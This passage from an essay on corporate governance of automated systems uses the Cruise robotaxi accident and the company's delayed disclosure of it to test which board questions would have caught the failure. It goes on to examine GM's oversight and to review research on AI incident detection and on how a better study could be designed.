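The car then stopped briefly. Its laser sensors had detected only the pedestrian's raised leg just before the collision, so the software wrongly classified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact, to get out of traffic. This car was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the edge of the lane. It drove on for about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath, and stopped when one wheel began turning at a different speed from the others. The whole sequence took about nine seconds from impact. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known that the car had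 hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's handling of the accident then became a second failure.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues online that the car moved with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a meeting that discusses the movement. Staff continue to tell reporters, well into the afternoon, that the car stopped immediately. |
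| 10:30 and 11:30 a.m. | Cruise tries to show a full video to the federal road safety agency (NHTSA) and then, by most staff accounts, to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The connection is poor, and nobody mentions the dragging. |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video. |
| 3:30 p.m. | City officials watch the video without interruption, notice the movement and ask about it. |
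| 10 October | Cruise's second written report to NHTSA says that there are no updates. |
| 13 October | Cruise sends the DMV the full video. |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits. |
| 2 November | Cruise's recall notice to NHTSA says that the car pulled the pedestrian forward. |
| 3 November | Cruise's third accident report to NHTSA also mentions this, which the first two did not. |

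The DMV said the video it saw on 3 October ended before the car moved again, and a forensic check could not determine which version Cruise had played. The DMV gave two reasons for the suspension: the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether other Cruise cars would respond safely to an accident with a pedestrian, and Cruise's omission had made the cars harder to evaluate. Cruise then recalled all 950 of its driverless systems, cut about a quarter of its staff and lost most of its senior leaders.

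Suppose Cruise's board had asked the seven questions a month before the accident.

| Question | Likely answer in September 2023 | Captures the failure? | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do our controls comply with the rules? | Yes. Cruise has its permits | No | Knowledge |
| Does a person oversee the system? | Yes. Remote staff respond to collisions | No | Coverage |
| What serious incidents have we had, and what did we change? | No injured pedestrians in about five million miles | No | Coverage |
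| Do we have an incident response plan? | Yes. There is a playbook for the most serious incidents | No | Knowledge |
| What is the most harm the system could do before someone stopped it? | A fatal collision, probably with no mention of what the car does afterwards | Probably not | Coverage |
| What has changed since the last test, and who has repeated it? | A list of software updates, none of them an obvious cause | No | Coverage |
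| In our last drill, who took charge, and how long did it take to stop the system? | Unknown, but a realistic drill might have shown that nobody was in charge | Perhaps, for the response | Knowledge |

The questions do much worse on the Cruise case than on Knight. Knight's losses grew with every minute the system ran, so a question about speed and limits would have come close to the problem. The Cruise car did its damage in seconds, through a behavior its designers considered a safety feature. If a director had asked what a car did after a minor collision, "it pulls over" would have sounded like a good answer.

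The clean record would also have been reassuring, but by the rule of three, five million miles without injuring a pedestrian is consistent with a true rate as high as one injury every 1.7 million miles. NHTSA's later investigation covered three other incidents involving pedestrians, two of which the agency knew about only from social media. If these came before October, asking about near misses might have revealed more than asking about injuries.

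The exact sequence was so unusual that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called it an "edge case". But Cruise's recall notice described a more general weakness, which was that the car might pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Engineers could have tested for that with a dummy, without imagining a second driver. A precondition question such as "What can a car do after a collision before a person has looked?" might have led them to try, but that question is easy to write in hindsight and isn't one of the seven.

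The board had a much better chance of catching the poor response. If it had asked again on 4 October about serious incidents, well over 100 employees could have given the true answer, nearly three weeks before the suspension. Waiting for the next quarterly meeting would probably have been too late.

Even then, the directors might have heard that regulators knew everything. On the day of the suspension, Cruise's chief legal officer still wrote that the company had shown the DMV the full video. The directors would have needed evidence from outside the company, such as a written summary of the accident that the DMV had confirmed receiving. Better disclosure could not have undone the pedestrian's injuries, and it might not have saved the permits, because the DMV was also concerned about the cars.

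The playbook shows why a written plan is weak evidence. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". More than 200 people joined and left an online "war room", several staff briefed officials without having seen the full video, and Cruise disbanded its crisis team within a day. A paralegal decided alone that the second report to NHTSA needed no changes. A drill with a realistic number of participants could have exposed at least some of these problems.

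### What General Motors knew

The questions are harder to test against GM's board. Fortune (2024) reported that GM had largely let Cruise run independently, despite close communication with its leaders. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, also sat on Cruise's board, and The Autopian asked why a report so critical of Cruise's managers contained little about the directors who oversaw them.

Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM, and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about what Cruise told GM. Readers therefore cannot use the report to establish what GM's directors could have learned in the first weeks of October.

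The report does show that a fairly simple question from GM, the parent company, helped get a missing fact into an accident report within days. After speaking with GM around the start of November, Cruise's chief legal officer asked whether any report to NHTSA had mentioned the second movement. Neither of the first two accident reports had, and after further urging from GM, Cruise added it to the third. Cruise was already preparing to include it in the recall notice, however, and the addition came a month after the accident and more than a week after the suspension.

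Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that staff had set out to mislead regulators. However, it did not interview the regulators, and it noted some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. Later proceedings have made it less clear whether Cruise was honest. Cruise reached a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, in which prosecutors hold off on prosecuting as long as a company meets certain conditions, according to Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*. Bloomberg Law's *GM’s Cruise Must Battle Investors’ Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025) reports that, in a suit by GM's investors, a judge found it plausible that Cruise and its cofounder had intentionally misdirected them after the accident. The judge later released GM and its executives because they had not made the statements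 at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). If anyone at Cruise did conceal facts, a director who asked might have received a false answer, and the replay would be too generous in assuming an honest manager.

Cruise responded to the accident partly by creating a chief safety officer position that would report to the chief executive. The bank studies suggest that reporting directly to the board would have been better.

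### What two cases can show

A single case is enough to show that a question can fail. Knight's board could have asked whether the company complied with the rules and received a sincere but wrong answer, so no board should rely on that question alone. Showing that a question works reliably takes many more cases. If a question captured both failures, its true success rate could still be as low as 22%, by the same calculation as for clean test runs. If it captured 30 failures out of 30, that minimum would rise to about 90%.

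The two cases are also unusual because investigators could reconstruct them. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) describes failures that nobody can trace to a responsible unit, a contract owner or an audit trail. A replay would never include companies with failures like that. The 2026 agent incidents at OpenAI are more relevant to today's systems, but the public record contains less about what managers knew each day. Investigators also look for mistakes, so their reports probably make failures seem more preventable than they were.

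Neither case has a comparison group. Luu, who published a condensed version of the Quinn Emanuel report, argues that the behaviour it condemns is normal at technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than most. If that is right, questions about Cruise's culture would have drawn equally worrying answers at many companies that had no comparable accident. Boeing's directors had a similar difficulty before the door-plug accident, when they received many general warnings about quality.

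### Existing research and a better study

The closest thing to a systematic study is Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz's *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026). They searched reports of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, drawn from a public database, for signs of the monitoring, reporting and other safeguards that three sets of rules call for. In 77% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires after a system goes into use. The organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24, or 5%. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits.

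The 5% figure may understate how often companies detect their own incidents, because problems that a company finds and fixes itself rarely become public, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. If 1 in 100 internally detected incidents reached the database, compared with 1 in 2 of the others, the 24 internally detected incidents would represent 2,400 and the other 456 would represent 912. Companies would then be detecting about 72% of their own incidents. A true rate of 5% would be alarming for boards, since most of what they hear comes from inside the company.

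In the study, 88% of internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5% of the others. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers used how an incident was detected as one sign of monitoring. They also relied on keywords in public reports, which may not mention safeguards that existed, and the sample begins four years before the EU adopted the act. The study includes no companies without incidents and does not examine what boards asked, so it can't show whether any question would have helped.

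A better study would start with every failure above a certain size in one industry, such as all brokers that lost more than 10% of their equity to a software fault. It would match each with a similar company that had no such loss that year. The researchers would publish their questions beforehand. Reviewers who did not know which companies had failed would then answer the questions using documents from the time, and a second group would judge whether each answer was worrying. If a question drew worrying answers at 80% of the failed companies and 60% of the others, the study would need about 80 companies of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Eighty is a lot of failures, but testing whether a committee prevents them would take thousands of company-years. This study would need far less data because it starts from failures that have already happened.

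Getting the documents would be the main obstacle, because a company that has had no disaster has little reason to show its board papers to researchers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. Without these records, nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that existing definitions and reporting practices differ enough to make incidents hard to compare.

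Insurers may be in the best position to do this. Companies applying for cover often have to answer a fixed list of questions before anyone knows which of them will make a claim, so hindsight can't bias their answers. Insurers also have answers from companies that had no loss. The distributor could ask its insurer which questions have best predicted large claims, and add them to its own list.
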